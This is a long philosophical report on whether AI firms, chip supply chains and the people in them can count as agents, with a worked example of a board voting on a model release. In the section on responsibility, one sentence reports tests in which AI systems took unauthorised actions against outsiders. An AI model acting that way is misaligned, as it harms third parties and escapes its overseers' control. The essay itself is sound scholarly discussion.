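# Whether combined systems of firms, hardware supply chains and humans can count as agents

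## The question and the claims it contains

An artificial intelligence (AI) model does nothing until computers run it, and those computers need a datacentre with electricity and chips. The chips come from a factory that uses machines from other manufacturers. People at all these companies design, build and repair things and make decisions. The whole arrangement, called "the complex" here, includes the AI developer, the datacentre operator, the chip designer, the chip factory, the makers of its machines, the power supplier and the people who work for them.

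This report asks whether a combined system of firms, hardware supply chains and humans can count as an agent. An agent represents its surroundings, has goals, and acts on its representations to reach those goals. Philosophers have long applied this idea to firms and states, but it is much less clear whether it also fits a supply chain or an industry. The question is often mixed up with whether such a system is alive, whether it reproduces, and whether anything can be good or bad for it, but answering one of these questions does not settle the others.

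### One request, traced back

*Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes what happens when someone types a question to Gemini, Google's AI assistant. The edge of Google's network receives the request and passes it to a serving computer, which has trays of accelerators (chips specialised for the arithmetic of AI models) and a host tray with an ordinary processor and memory. Supporting models classify and route the request, and the accelerators compute the answer. In May 2025 the median text request used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity, of which the accelerators used 0.14 and the host 0.06. The remaining 0.04, roughly a sixth of the total, went to equipment that did no computing for the request, half to machines kept idle in case of a surge or a breakdown and half to cooling and power conversion.

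The total depends on what the measurement includes. It falls to 0.10 if only the accelerators in the most efficient datacentres are counted. Elsworth and colleagues left out the user's phone and the outside network because Google does not operate them, and left out model training because they studied only the answering of requests. Anyone who asks what the complex does or wants must similarly decide what to count as part of it.

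Google trains the model, runs the datacentre and designs accelerators, so one firm fills roles that several firms usually share. OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, is a clearer example of those roles being split between firms. *The politics of artificial intelligence supply chains* (Muldoon, Valdivia and Badger, 2025) traces its supply chain from mining to the disposal of hardware. OpenAI developed GPT-4, one of the models behind ChatGPT, on a supercomputer that Microsoft built in Iowa, and the chatbot answers users from datacentres around the world. Those datacentres use Nvidia chips, and a research firm estimated in 2023 that the service needed 30,000 of them. Nvidia designs its chips but leaves the manufacturing to others, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan, which makes about 90 per cent of AI chips. TSMC prints the circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML, in the Netherlands,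 builds.

ASML itself has more than 44,000 employees and 5,100 suppliers, according to its *Strategic report* for 2025. Memory for the chips comes from Micron and from Asian manufacturers, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026), and firms such as Applied Materials supply other factory equipment. Nvidia's report on minerals, which Muldoon and colleagues cite, lists 259 companies as sources of its tantalum, tin and gold. The datacentre also draws power from a local grid. Ireland's grid operator forecast in 2020 that datacentres would need about 27 per cent of the country's electricity by 2028.

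People work at each step. Machine learning engineers train the model, and data workers label its training material and rank its answers. For one labelling job, OpenAI relied on workers in Kenya who earned less than two dollars an hour. Technicians, many of them on short contracts, keep the datacentre running. At the chip factory, engineers tune the process until enough of the chips work for the factory to be profitable. Power plant operators and line crews keep the electricity on. These people are components of the complex, in the sense that their activity is part of its running. Some are also controllers, who direct it. In 2023, more than seven hundred OpenAI employees threatened to resign unless the board stepped down and reinstated the chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned, so for a few days employees who were ordinarily components had also acted as controllers by deciding who ran the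 company.

### One firm, one chain, one industry

The complex comes in three sizes, and a claim that holds at one size can fail at another. The smallest is a single firm, such as OpenAI or ASML, with a board, accounts and a legal name. The middle size is a single supply chain, which includes everything needed to make one product. The largest is the whole AI industry.

A firm has a register of its staff and property, but a supply chain has no such list, and researchers draw its boundaries differently. Muldoon and colleagues begin with minerals and end with electronic waste. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) includes those directly engaged in the chain and excludes legislatures and auditors. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, include investors, universities and public bodies that regulate or buy AI. Chains also overlap. If TSMC makes nine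 in ten AI chips, most rival chatbots depend on the same factories, and it is hard to say which chain those factories belong to. The 2026 map also shows OpenAI distributing its models through Google's cloud, although Google sells a competing assistant.

Cen and colleagues mapped the industry by starting from 36 model developers, searching month by month for public documents about them, and using a language model to extract the relationships each document described. They identified about 9,700 organisations from more than 13,000 documents, covering November 2022 to October 2026. Among companies, the best-connected tenth account for 80 per cent of the ties. A clustering algorithm sorted the network into blocs, including one around OpenAI and Microsoft, another around Anthropic and Amazon, and a third that includes DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, but 55 per cent of all ties run between blocs.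 Some ties form loops in which no firm is upstream of another. Microsoft has put more than 13 billion dollars into OpenAI, and OpenAI has committed to buying a further 250 billion dollars' worth of Microsoft's cloud services. ASML, at the far end of the supply chain from chatbots, holds about 11 per cent of the French model developer Mistral AI and is exploring the use of Mistral's models in its own products.

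The map therefore shows plenty of structure at the largest scale, but it is better evidence that ties exist than of how strong they are. It counts mentions of relationships rather than money or tonnage, misses private contracts, and is densest around the developers where the search began. Dense ties also don't prove unity, since competitors and opponents in court have ties too.

### Four claims

Writers who call an AI company "a kind of organism" or "already a superintelligence" may have any of four claims in mind:

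- The complex is an agent: it represents its surroundings, has goals, and acts on the representations to reach the goals.
- It is an organism: a living system whose parts work together to keep the whole going, with little conflict among them.
- It is an evolutionary individual: a unit that varies, has offspring and passes on its traits, so that natural selection can act on it as a whole.
- It has interests: things can go better or worse for the complex itself, apart from what anyone else wants from it.

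Familiar cases show that some of these claims can be true without the others. A mule grows, heals, looks for food and can suffer, so it is an organism and an agent and has interests, but mules are almost always sterile and don't form a lineage of their own. Viruses multiply and evolve, but many biologists don't consider them alive. A thermostat measures and corrects the temperature of a room, much as a body keeps its own temperature steady, but it makes none of its own parts and isn't alive.

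A court is an example of agency without feeling. Its judges hear evidence, vote and issue a ruling, which can differ from what any one of them would have written. The philosopher Christian List counts courts, firms and states as agents in the full sense. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) reports List's further view that a collective needs no consciousness of its own to be an agent. If a higher court overturns the ruling, the judges may mind, but it would be odd to say that the court is hurt. A newborn child is the opposite case. Things go well or badly for it from birth, and the law gives it rights, but Fourie points out that it cannot yet change its legal position by its own actions.

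*The Many-Body Problem of the Data Centre* (Korecki and Carissimo, 2026) argues that a datacentre, one part of the complex, resembles a living body. Its wall separates inside from outside as a membrane does, its cooling holds the air between 18 and 27 degrees and the humidity between 40 and 60 per cent, and its parts are replaced one at a time as they wear out. But the paper also says that the datacentre acts "without desire of its own" and that for now it cannot reproduce without human help. An animal's nervous system works for the animal's survival, whereas a datacentre's computing works for customers and keeps the building going only because they pay. The paper therefore attributes something like life to the datacentre, but not goals or independent reproduction. Even the comparison to life is generous, since it rests on a list of resemblances with no rule for how many are enough, and people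 set the temperature and change the parts.

It is easy to slide from one claim to the next without noticing. Slee (2023), in *What Kind of Thing is Artificial Intelligence?*, warns against thinking of AI as an organism and suggests corporations and ant colonies as better comparisons, because both act without a central decider. He writes that successful groups act in their "own" interests, but also that corporations have no values or points of view in the way that people do. Both statements can be true, but only if "interests" means what the group's behaviour tends to promote. Whether anything is good or bad *for* the group is a separate question, which the examples of colonies and corporations don't settle.

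### Artificial men and social organisms

The question is older than AI. Thomas Hobbes opened *Leviathan* (1651) by describing the state as an artificial man, with sovereignty as its soul, magistrates as its joints and civil war as its death. On his account, a crowd becomes one person when a single representative acts for all of them, and the unity lies in the representative rather than in the citizens. His account can be applied to the complex. A firm has directors who can speak for it, but nobody can sign agreements on behalf of a whole supply chain.

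Herbert Spencer's version was biological. In his essay "The Social Organism" (1860), he compared societies with animals and found that both grow, become more complex as they grow, have parts that come to depend on one another, and outlive those parts. He also noted differences. In an animal, only one special tissue feels, whereas in a society every member feels and the whole has no feeling of its own. He concluded that the life of the society must serve the lives of its members. Spencer, the most famous defender of the social organism, therefore accepted the claim about organisms but rejected the claim about interests. Samuel Butler extended the comparison to machines in 1863, and Korecki and Carissimo place their work in his tradition.

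### Descriptions that do without an agent

One current alternative avoids the language of bodies and wills. Herrera (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, borrows the idea of a regime from studies of technological change. A regime is a fairly stable arrangement of technologies, infrastructure, markets, institutions, habits and rules. In his AI regime, finance pays for infrastructure, infrastructure makes more capable models possible, and the prospect of higher productivity from those models draws in more finance. This loop can continue without anyone, or anything, intending it. Herrera presents this as a framework, not a tested theory, and allows that the promised productivity may not appear.

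On the same view, AI can become infrastructure, like railways and power grids, when other people organise their work around it, they need access to it to take part, and replacing it would cause serious disruption. Others compare AI to institutions instead. Harvard University's *rethinking and reframing superintelligence* (2025) quotes the economist Glen Weyl, who regards corporations, democracies, religions and cultures as superintelligence that already surrounds us. He adds that digital systems become dangerous when engineers separate them from people, because the systems then lack the feedback that would keep them in balance.

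In Fourie's summary, List argues that social science already describes firms and states as pursuing goals and could not make sense of their behaviour otherwise. By this standard, describing a system as an agent is useful if its behaviour can't be understood without attributing goals to it. A single firm seems to meet the standard, since it is hard to explain why ASML bought into Mistral AI without saying what ASML was trying to achieve. The standard is harder to meet for the industry as a whole. If Herrera's loop and the separate aims of the firms inside it already account for the growth of datacentres, attributing a further aim to the industry explains nothing more.

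### What depends on the answer

Responsibility comes first because it is already a problem. Fourie discusses incidents in which AI systems under test took unauthorised actions against outsiders, and observes that nobody has attributed these actions to a particular agent, whether the company as a whole or the developers who set up the tests. Cen and colleagues find the same difficulty along the supply chain, because when many organisations build a system together, liability is divided among them. The law has a workable answer for a single firm, since a corporation can own property, make contracts and be sued in its own name without a court first deciding whether it is a moral agent. A supply chain has no such standing, so calling it an agent would blame something that no one can sue, and might let the firms in it off lightly.

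Regulators must also choose what to target. Muldoon and colleagues cite the argument that AI chips make a good point of control because they are easy to detect and count and come from very few makers. This works whether or not the supply chain is an agent, because the bottleneck exists either way. But whether the chain is an agent affects how a regulator should expect it to respond. Separate firms will each protect their own position, and some will gain from a rule that hurts the rest, whereas a single agent would adjust as a whole. Herrera would have governments check individual systems for safety and accuracy, but also watch for dependence, concentration and arrangements that have become too costly to reverse.

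The remaining issue is whether the complex itself could be wronged, in addition to the humans involved. When an operator closes a datacentre, workers may lose their jobs, investors their money and users a service. If the complex has interests of its own, the closure may harm it too. Whether an AI model inside the complex has interests is a separate question, because a model could be capable of suffering even if the company around it is not. Spencer similarly held that citizens can feel but the society they form cannot.

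## How a single organisation can be an agent

A firm is the easiest of the three sizes of system to test for agency, because its board votes and its officers carry out the results. Since the 1970s, several philosophers have argued that these procedures give a firm beliefs and goals beyond those of the people in it. Much of their argument relies on a puzzle about voting.

### Beliefs, goals and the means to act

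In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) defines an agent as something with representational states, which encode how things are; motivational states, which encode how it would like things to be; and a capacity to act on its surroundings, guided by both. Someone who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants tea and goes to fetch it has all three.

An AI developer can also meet the conditions for agency. Its safety tests, accounts and sales forecasts represent its situation, and its charter and yearly targets set its goals. When the forecasts show that demand will outgrow its computing capacity, its officers sign a contract with a datacentre operator. No one in the company needs to know all of this. The forecaster may not know the charter, and the officer who signs the contract may not have read the forecast.

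In List's view, a company is an agent as long as an observer has to treat it as one to explain what it does, even if its directors fight over its direction for years. An observer gains nothing by treating the pedestrians on a street as an agent. List doesn't count strikers as a collective agent either, even though they coordinate and may share an aim, because the individual workers are still the ones acting.

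List argues by comparison with physics that social scientists need to attribute goals to firms. Physicists believe in electromagnetic fields because they can't explain certain phenomena without them. Economists model firms as rational agents that maximise profit, and List suggests that a firm may fit this model better than any human does. The justification for attributing goals to firms is provisional, since a better theory might not include them.

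List disagrees with the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who holds that anything is an agent if we can usefully predict its behaviour by crediting it with beliefs and desires. For List, successful prediction is only evidence that the three conditions hold. So in his view, a company is an agent only if something inside it forms its beliefs and goals.

### The flow chart and the rules

In 1979 the American philosopher Peter French proposed an account of how a corporation can be an agent. As Fourie summarises his view, a corporation has an internal decision structure made up of an organisational flow chart, which shows who holds which post and who answers to whom, and a set of rules that determine when a decision is the corporation's.

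Suppose an AI developer is deciding whether to release a model. An engineer recommends it, the head of safety signs a test report, the finance chief adds a forecast and the board votes. The engineer may want a promotion, and one director may owe the chief executive a favour. The decision structure French describes subordinates these private aims and combines the separate acts into one corporate decision. When a director raises her hand for release at a properly called meeting, her gesture is also part of the company's decision. If an employee puts the model online the night before the vote, the company has not released it, because the employee bypassed the structure.

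French also argued that a crowd becomes a different crowd when its members change, while a company can replace its whole staff one by one and remain the same company. The company persists because its posts and rules stay in place when people leave.

Critics objected that real companies often don't make decisions the way their organisation charts prescribe. Such a company could still be an agent, because informal habits can also be a structure, although an investigator would have to find those habits by watching people at work. The objection is stronger if one person makes every decision and the board only signs, because the structure then doesn't combine different people's views.

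Manuel Velasquez objects that every corporate action starts with some member, and that the corporation only shapes and carries out what its members intend. According to Fourie, Velasquez later added that people have intrinsic intentionality, because each has a conscious mind in which beliefs and purposes literally reside. A company has only "as-if" intentionality, which we ascribe to it by analogy or because the law requires it. French's flow chart doesn't answer this objection, since members' intentions might pass through it unchanged. A defender of corporate agency has to show that a company can reach a judgement that its members' own opinions don't already contain.

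### Three directors and one release

Suppose a company's board has three directors, Ana, Ben and Carla. They agree that the company should release a new model if, and only if, it is safe enough and will be profitable, but they disagree about the facts.

| | Is the model safe enough? | Will it pay? | Release it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | yes | yes |
| Ben | yes | no | no |
| Carla | no | yes | no |
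| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each director's views are consistent. Ben opposes the release because he thinks the model would lose money, and Carla opposes it because she thinks the model is unsafe. But by majority vote, the board holds that the model is safe enough, that it would be profitable, and that these two conditions together justify a release, yet also that the company should not release it. Legal scholars first noticed this pattern in courts with several judges, where it is called the "doctrinal paradox". Philosophers usually call it the "discursive dilemma".

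Given the rule that the directors share, a board can answer the three questions consistently in only four ways. It can say yes to everything, no to everything, or yes to just one of the first two questions and no to the release. None of these matches the majority view on all three questions, so a consistent board has to overrule a majority of its members on at least one. If it says yes to everything, it releases a model that two of its three directors want to hold back. If it decides against the release on grounds of safety or profit, it denies something that two directors believe.

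List and Pettit, in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, proved in 2002 that majority voting is not the only method with this problem. They considered every possible rule for turning the judgements of members into the judgements of a group, and asked for four things:

- The rule works for any combination of judgements the members might bring, provided that each member is consistent.
- It gives every member equal weight, so that if two members swap their views the result stays the same.
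- It treats all questions alike, so that a pattern of votes that settles one question settles any other in the same way.
- It leaves the group with a view on every question, with no contradictions and with acceptance of whatever follows from its views.

No rule can do all four when the questions include two separate claims and whether both are true. The votes above prove this for a board of three. Three claims have exactly two supporters each: that the model is safe enough (Ana and Ben), that it will be profitable (Ana and Carla), and that at least one of these is false (Ben and Carla). If members count equally and the rule treats all questions alike, all three claims must get the same verdict. If the board accepts them all, it contradicts itself. If it rejects them all, it must accept their opposites, because it has to take a view on every question. It then holds that the model is unsafe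 and unprofitable, and also that it is safe and profitable.

List and Pettit (2002) compare their result with Kenneth Arrow's theorem about elections, which shows that no method of combining people's rankings of options into one ranking can meet a few modest conditions at once. A company that wants a consistent position has to give up at least one of the four requirements, and each choice leads to a different kind of company.

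### What a company can give up

*A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) shows that majority votes stay consistent if the members' views have a certain structure. A board has this structure if its directors can be seated in a row so that, on every question, those who say yes are at one end and those who say no are at the other. With an odd number of directors, the majority then always agrees with the person in the middle, whose views are consistent. Ana, Ben and Carla can't be seated this way. Anyone who is alone on a question must sit at an end, and Ana is alone on the release, Ben on profit and Carla on safety. If Carla had answered no to everything, Ben could sit in the middle and the board would adopt his views. But a company can't rely on its directors' views having this structure.

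A company could drop the requirement that everyone's judgement has equal weight and let the chief executive decide. Later proofs showed that if it keeps the other three requirements, the only alternative is for one person's judgement to settle every question. The company is then consistent, but only because its opinions are that person's.

The board could instead give up having a view on every question and accept only what all its directors accept. Ana, Ben and Carla disagree on all three questions, so their board would have no opinion on safety, profit or the release. A learned society can function that way, but a company whose customers are waiting for an answer will find it difficult.

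The remaining choice is to treat some questions differently from others. Under a premise-based procedure, the directors vote only on safety and profit, the board derives its decision on the release from the results, and the company releases the model. Under a conclusion-based procedure, they vote only on the release, and the company holds the model back, but the board has no agreed reason for its decision. A regulator who asks whether the company considers its model safe will get only the three directors' individual opinions.

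A premise-based board can hold an opinion that none of its members share, an extreme case that List mentions. Suppose the board adds a third requirement, that the release be legal. Ana now doubts the safety, Ben the profit and Carla the legality. Each requirement passes by two votes to one, so the company releases the model, although all three directors think it shouldn't. Only the company can be said to have judged that the release met the requirements, and its staff will write the announcement and sign up customers on the basis of that judgement.

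The directors' votes still determine everything the company judges, so no mysterious force above them is needed. Philosophers call this relation supervenience, meaning that the company's judgements can't differ unless something about its members' contributions differs. But the directors' views on a particular question don't always determine the company's answer to that question. Suppose that Ben and Carla, on the original board, had each thought the model both unsafe and unprofitable. The directors would still have split the same way on the release, with Ana for it and the other two against. Yet the premise-based board would have rejected both premises and held the model back instead of releasing it.

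List and Pettit conclude in their 2011 book *Group Agency* that a rational group must "develop a mind of its own". The puzzle of inconsistent majority votes gives them good grounds for saying that a company's judgements can differ from its members' judgements. It is weaker evidence about how often this happens. The problem doesn't arise when a board votes on one isolated resolution. It is more likely to arise over time, because investors and regulators hold the company to its earlier decisions. If the board approves a safety report in March and a revenue forecast in April, it can't easily ignore them when it votes in May.

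Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, points out that Pettit's groups become agents by undertaking to reason together. But it seems that only an agent can give an undertaking, so the group would already have to be an agent. The difficulty seems manageable for a company. The founders sign the articles of association as individuals, and each new director accepts them on joining. The company begins to make its own judgements once the directors use the procedure the founders set up.

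### Corporations as artificial intelligence

A leading AI textbook defines an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators. In *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures* (2012), the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers argues that corporations fit this definition and are also intelligent, because they store knowledge and draw conclusions from it. Some of this knowledge is in databases, reports and memos, but most of it is in what employees know and can do, including their sense of how people do things at that company. Part of the reasoning happens through established business processes. The rest happens when someone makes a proposal and colleagues check it against the company's goals and priorities before anybody acts.

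Kuipers treats a corporation's separateness from its members as a matter of degree. A tiny corporation is in effect the same agent as its creators, whereas a large one is distinct from even its most powerful member. His example is Apple, which fired its founder Steve Jobs in 1985 and couldn't have done so if the two had been the same agent. Kuipers accepts that the firing can be described as office politics among senior managers, but he thinks this is also how a corporation makes decisions, much as rival signals between neurons determine which neurons fire.

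The Apple case proves less than he suggests. It shows that Apple was not Steve Jobs, but a sceptic can reply that Apple was the managers who outvoted him. The struggle over Sam Altman at OpenAI in 2023 has the same limitation, although there the board lost. Ruling out the sceptic's reading requires a case in which the company's position differs from that of everyone who had a say, so the voting puzzle is the better argument.

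Kuipers has a stronger example from the law on corporate goals. In 2010 a Delaware court found that the directors of craigslist, a classified advertising website, had failed in their duty to a shareholder, eBay, by protecting the company's culture at the expense of shareholder value. Kuipers reads the law as allowing a continuing business to consider employees, customers and the environment, as long as it can justify this by the long-term benefit to shareholders. Even so, the case shows that the legal form directors choose for a company can give it a goal they would rather set aside.

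He also lists ways corporations differ from people. They probably aren't conscious, and they can split, merge and own one another. He says they also lack imagination and depend on individuals such as Steve Jobs to picture a product that doesn't exist yet. In 2012, before today's AI models, he thought artificial systems were far behind humans in imagination too.

List suggests that group agents are a special case of AI that runs on social "hardware" instead of electronics. On this view, agency depends on how a system works, not on what it is made of, so brains, computers and organisations can all support it. The logician Rohit Parikh's term "social software" fits this idea, since a voting procedure is a computation that people carry out. But List notes that people make up a group agent, which can't do anything unless some of them act, whereas the designers of an AI system only create it, and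 it may need little from them once it is running. AI systems have no members whose judgements need combining, so the voting theorem has no counterpart for them.

### Are group agents fictions?

Many philosophers accept that it is useful to say companies have beliefs, but deny that this is literally true. In *Groups as fictional agents*, Moen (2023) challenges List and Pettit's realism along these lines. Pettit's answer depends on what a critic means by "fiction", and he distinguishes three possible meanings.

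When a company tells a regulator that it believes its model is safe, its officers must act accordingly, and others can complain if the company later contradicts itself. The critic may mean that "the company believes its model is safe" is only a metaphor, but a metaphor would not create these commitments.

Alternatively, the beliefs may belong to an individual whom everyone agrees to treat as the company's voice. Hobbes took this view of the state, placing its unity in its representative. Pettit can accept this for a company in which one person's word settles everything. But it doesn't work for a premise-based board, because the spokesperson who announces the release may be reporting a judgement that neither she nor any director holds.

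The third possibility is that a complete theory of the social world could leave out group agents. List and Pettit reply that groups show patterns we will miss if we look only at individuals. Pettit (2023) extends the claim to the bodies that govern societies and represent them abroad.

Moen disputes this last reply in another paper. He argues that treating groups as agents doesn't help us predict them, because List and Pettit's account neglects how members behave when they know the procedure. Ben, for example, believes the model is safe but opposes its release, and under the premise-based procedure his honest votes will help bring the release about. If he votes that the model is unsafe, the safety premise fails by two votes to one and he gets the outcome he wants. The minutes will then record that the company considers its model unsafe, even though two of its three directors think it is safe.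 Carla can also block the release by voting that the model won't pay. To predict the board's next decision, we would therefore need to know what Ben wants.

This is a serious difficulty for the claim that group agency is indispensable for prediction. It is a smaller problem for the claim that groups have attitudes, because the company will act on the recorded judgement whatever Ben's motive was. Strategic voting also appeals only to directors who care more about the outcome than the reasons. If Ben wants the company to have an accurate view of its model's safety, or has to defend his vote to the safety team, he has little to gain from misreporting his view. How much a company's stated beliefs help predict its behaviour therefore depends on its incentives and openness, and an observer can check this for each company.

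### Many individuals and nothing else

Kirk Ludwig, another philosopher, holds that all actions belong to individuals and that talk of group agents is a manner of speaking. He would say that the only agents in the boardroom are Ana, Ben and Carla. Suppose two people carry a table upstairs. The table's going up is one event, and each of them is an agent of it. When we say that "they" carried it, we don't mean that a third agent helped. Ludwig analyses all group action this way, so even a random collection of people does something together if each of them does something. His analysis needs a further step for companies, because one officer's signature can bind thousands of people who have never met her. Her signature counts as the company's because people have accepted rules that give her this role.

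List answers reductions of this kind by arguing that contributing to an action doesn't make it one's own. Ben's honest vote on safety helped to produce the release, but he neither intended to release the model nor released it. A list of each director's acts would contain three sets of votes and no decision to release. Ludwig can reply that the decision is just what the directors must count as a decision under their rules. The two sides then agree about every event in the room, but disagree about whether a judgement produced by a procedure counts as a belief if it guides what many people do. Someone who thinks a belief is whatever guides action in this way will side with List, while someone who thinks a belief has to be in a conscious mind will side with Velasquez and Ludwig.

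In *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, Spiegel (2026) uses evolutionary research to argue against group agents. She relies on the psychologist Michael Tomasello, who compared how chimpanzees and human children cooperate. When chimpanzees hunt monkeys, each tries to get the prey for itself and adjusts only its position to theirs, like people running to the same shelter in a storm. Early humans hunted with a common aim, and each knew both roles in the hunt. Later, in groups too large for everyone to know each other, humans followed shared conventions. On Spiegel's account, individuals in both kinds of human group adjust their intentions to one another, and the resulting synchronised intention is still located in the individuals. They must all share at least one intention, the wish to belong to the group.

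She then argues that speaking of what a company wants may be convenient, but that convenience doesn't bring anything into existence. She compares this to thermodynamics, which describes a gas more simply than statistical mechanics does but reduces to it completely. The comparison may not help her, since few physicists conclude from the reduction that gases have no temperature. If a company's beliefs are related to its members as temperature is to molecules, those beliefs could be real even though a sufficiently long description of the individuals would account for them.

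She sees no need to bring in a group mind when a majority vote produces a contradiction, as in the voting puzzle. One could say that the attempt to form a collective view has failed, or relax the conditions until the members can accept a result. But List and Pettit also recommend relaxing the conditions, and a premise-based procedure is one way to do it. Ana, Ben and Carla may all assent to the procedure's result because they value having a working board. They still don't believe the result, so assenting to it doesn't make the company's judgement their own.

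Spiegel's account fits a hunting party better than a large firm. A technician on a six-month contract may not care about the company's plans and only want to be paid. His wish to belong is enough to meet Spiegel's minimum, but it is almost no help in predicting what the company will do. The aim that coordinates his work with the engineers' work is in a plan, and the people who wrote it may have left. Spiegel is right, though, to demand an example in which the group-level description actually explains something, which she says List and Pettit don't supply. The craigslist ruling is a reasonable candidate for goals, but the best examples for beliefs are still invented ones, like the board of three. A study of how real boards reconcile their resolutions would be more useful than another thought experiment.

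### When AI systems fill some of the seats

So far every vote has come from a person. In many places the law requires directors to be people, but a company can still let an AI system decide a question in practice, for instance by automatically adopting its safety verdict. Suppose a system takes over Carla's part in this way. The impossibility theorem still applies, because its proof depends on the pattern of votes and not on who casts them, so a board that combines people and AI faces the same dilemma and has the same ways out.

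If copies of one model hold two of the three seats and always answer alike, they win every vote. The contradiction then disappears, provided the model is consistent, because the majority always matches the model's views. But the company has in effect chosen the option of letting one member decide everything, even though its rules still give each seat an equal vote. Its judgements are no longer distinct from the model's. A company that fills more and more posts with the same system might therefore look like a large organisation but be close to Kuipers's tiny corporation, which he couldn't tell apart from its creators.

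An AI system could also reconcile the directors' votes. To produce a coherent policy, it would have to drop the majority's view on safety, on profit or on the release. A premise-based procedure settles in advance and in public which view to drop. If the system chooses case by case, then it, despite having no vote, decides what the company believes whenever the directors are divided in this way.

List distinguishes making up an agent from merely causing one. The system in Carla's seat helps to make up the company's judgement, as she did, while the engineers who trained it, perhaps at another firm, only influenced that judgement from outside. List expects the boundaries between biological, electronic and social hardware to blur as technology extends social systems, and a board that includes such a system would be an example.

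The objectors would find it harder to explain an organisation in which an installed system makes the decisions. Ludwig's analysis requires individual agents to perform the actions, Velasquez's requires conscious minds in which the intentions originate, and Spiegel's requires members who wish to belong. Each could attribute the decisions to the people who installed the system, which is plausible when those people can foresee what it will decide and less so when they can't. They could also treat the system as an individual agent, but Velasquez would then have to accept that it has a conscious mind or give up his requirement.

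Kuipers imagined an extreme case, a corporation with no human workers or even shareholders, perhaps in finance. It would own property, make contracts and sue its debtors. On a theory that recognises only human agents, nobody except the firm's founders would be doing any of this. List's three conditions would apply to it as they do to any other company.

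## Tests for where an agent begins and ends

A supply chain has no register of its members, so it is hard to know where to look for an agent in it. Several researchers have proposed tests that use measurements to locate an agent, if there is one. In principle, such a test could show that the agent is a department, a company, or a company and its suppliers combined.

### Changing what an action leads to

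*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that agents are systems that would act differently if their actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent by this definition, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

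Their smallest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. A piece of cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one. The floor is icy, so the mouse lands where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and slips the opposite way the rest of the time. If it steps right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. Suppose the ice gets worse and the mouse slips three times in four. A mouse that learns this should step left, away from where the cheese probably is, because it will probably slip to the right. On the original ice, a clockwork toy that always steps right would do as well as the mouse, but it would keep stepping right on the worse ice.

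An experimenter can find out what the mouse is after by cutting the links between its steps, its position and the cheese. If the mouse gets fed equally often wherever it lands, it should stop caring how slippery the floor is. That would show that its position was only a means to the cheese. If its steps have no effect on anything, it should stop responding to the cheese as well. Kenton and colleagues turn these checks into an algorithm that changes one part of a system at a time and labels each variable as a decision, a goal or neither.

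### An operator, a factory and the pair

Suppose a datacentre operator sells computing capacity to AI developers and decides each quarter how many chips to order. If new software doubles the work each chip can do, or if developers start paying half as much for computing, the operator will revise its orders once it knows. If developers switch to a flat fee that doesn't depend on capacity, the operator will stop reacting to changes in chip speed. The operator therefore treats capacity as a means to profit, and it passes the test.

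The chip factory has a two-year contract to fill the operator's orders, up to a ceiling, at a fixed price. Its output rises and falls with the orders, but for any given order it would make the same number of chips whether they ended up in a busy datacentre or an abandoned warehouse. Kenton and colleagues discuss a similar case, a thermostat. If someone alters the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will not adapt, so it isn't an agent by itself. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Likewise, the factory together with the managers who negotiate its contracts can pass the test over a period longer than two years.

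The result also depends on which of the factory's actions we consider. The factory can fail the test for its output, within some range of prices, and pass it for its production process. The contract covers how many chips it delivers but not how it makes them, and the engineers would change the process if a new chemical began to ruin half the output. No contract is completely fixed, though, and if chip prices rose tenfold, the managers might pay the penalty and sell to someone else.

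The operator and the factory, treated as one system, pass the test because the system adapts. When computing becomes more valuable, the operator orders more chips, the factory makes them and capacity grows. But the operator does all the adapting, and the result would be the same if the operator were a single agent using the factory as a tool.

Once the contract ends, each firm negotiates for its own profit. Kenton and colleagues analyse a comparable arrangement in machine learning, in which an actor chooses actions and a critic predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor aims only to follow the critic's advice, and the critic aims only to predict correctly. Their algorithm for identifying agents finds two, with different goals. In a model with fewer variables, there is one agent, which influences the reward. They accept both models as accurate. The operator and the factory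 could similarly be two agents in a detailed model and one agent in a coarse model.

A more informative test would be a change that benefits the pair but hurts one of the firms. Suppose a redesign would cost the factory 5 million dollars and earn the operator 8 million. A single agent would go ahead with it, but separate firms would do so only if the operator agreed to compensate the factory, which would depend on how well they bargain.

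The method can mistake agents with a shared goal for a single agent. When Kenton and colleagues model a person and a robot that both act for the person's benefit, the algorithm assigns all the decisions to one agent, which they regard as an error. It would also merge the operator and the factory if a parent company had both maximise the group's profit. Merging them might be right if the parent coordinates their decisions, but wrong if two independent managements are merely paid the same bonus.

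The whole industry could pass the test even if no single decision-maker controlled it. If AI services stopped earning money, many firms would each cut spending on datacentres, and an observer who saw only the total would mistake these separate cuts for one decision-maker's response.

Running the test on real firms would take experiments in which someone changes what a firm's orders lead to, makes sure the firm knows, holds everything else fixed and waits for the firm to adjust. Kenton and colleagues assume that such data are available, and leave working from observation alone to later research. Their proof that the algorithm is correct also assumes that agents always choose the best available option. They apply the algorithm to the mouse and to models of machine learning systems, and mention the price-setting firm only as an illustration. Sudden outside changes, such as an export ban or a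 new electricity tariff, could replace some of the experiments, but they usually affect several things at once.

### Information carried from month to month

*The information theory of individuality* (Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2020) tests for persistence instead of goals. It defines an individual as an aggregate that carries information from its past into its future. An individual doesn't need a membrane or offspring and can contain other individuals, and individuality comes in degrees. This is a weaker condition than agency, since something can persist without pursuing anything.

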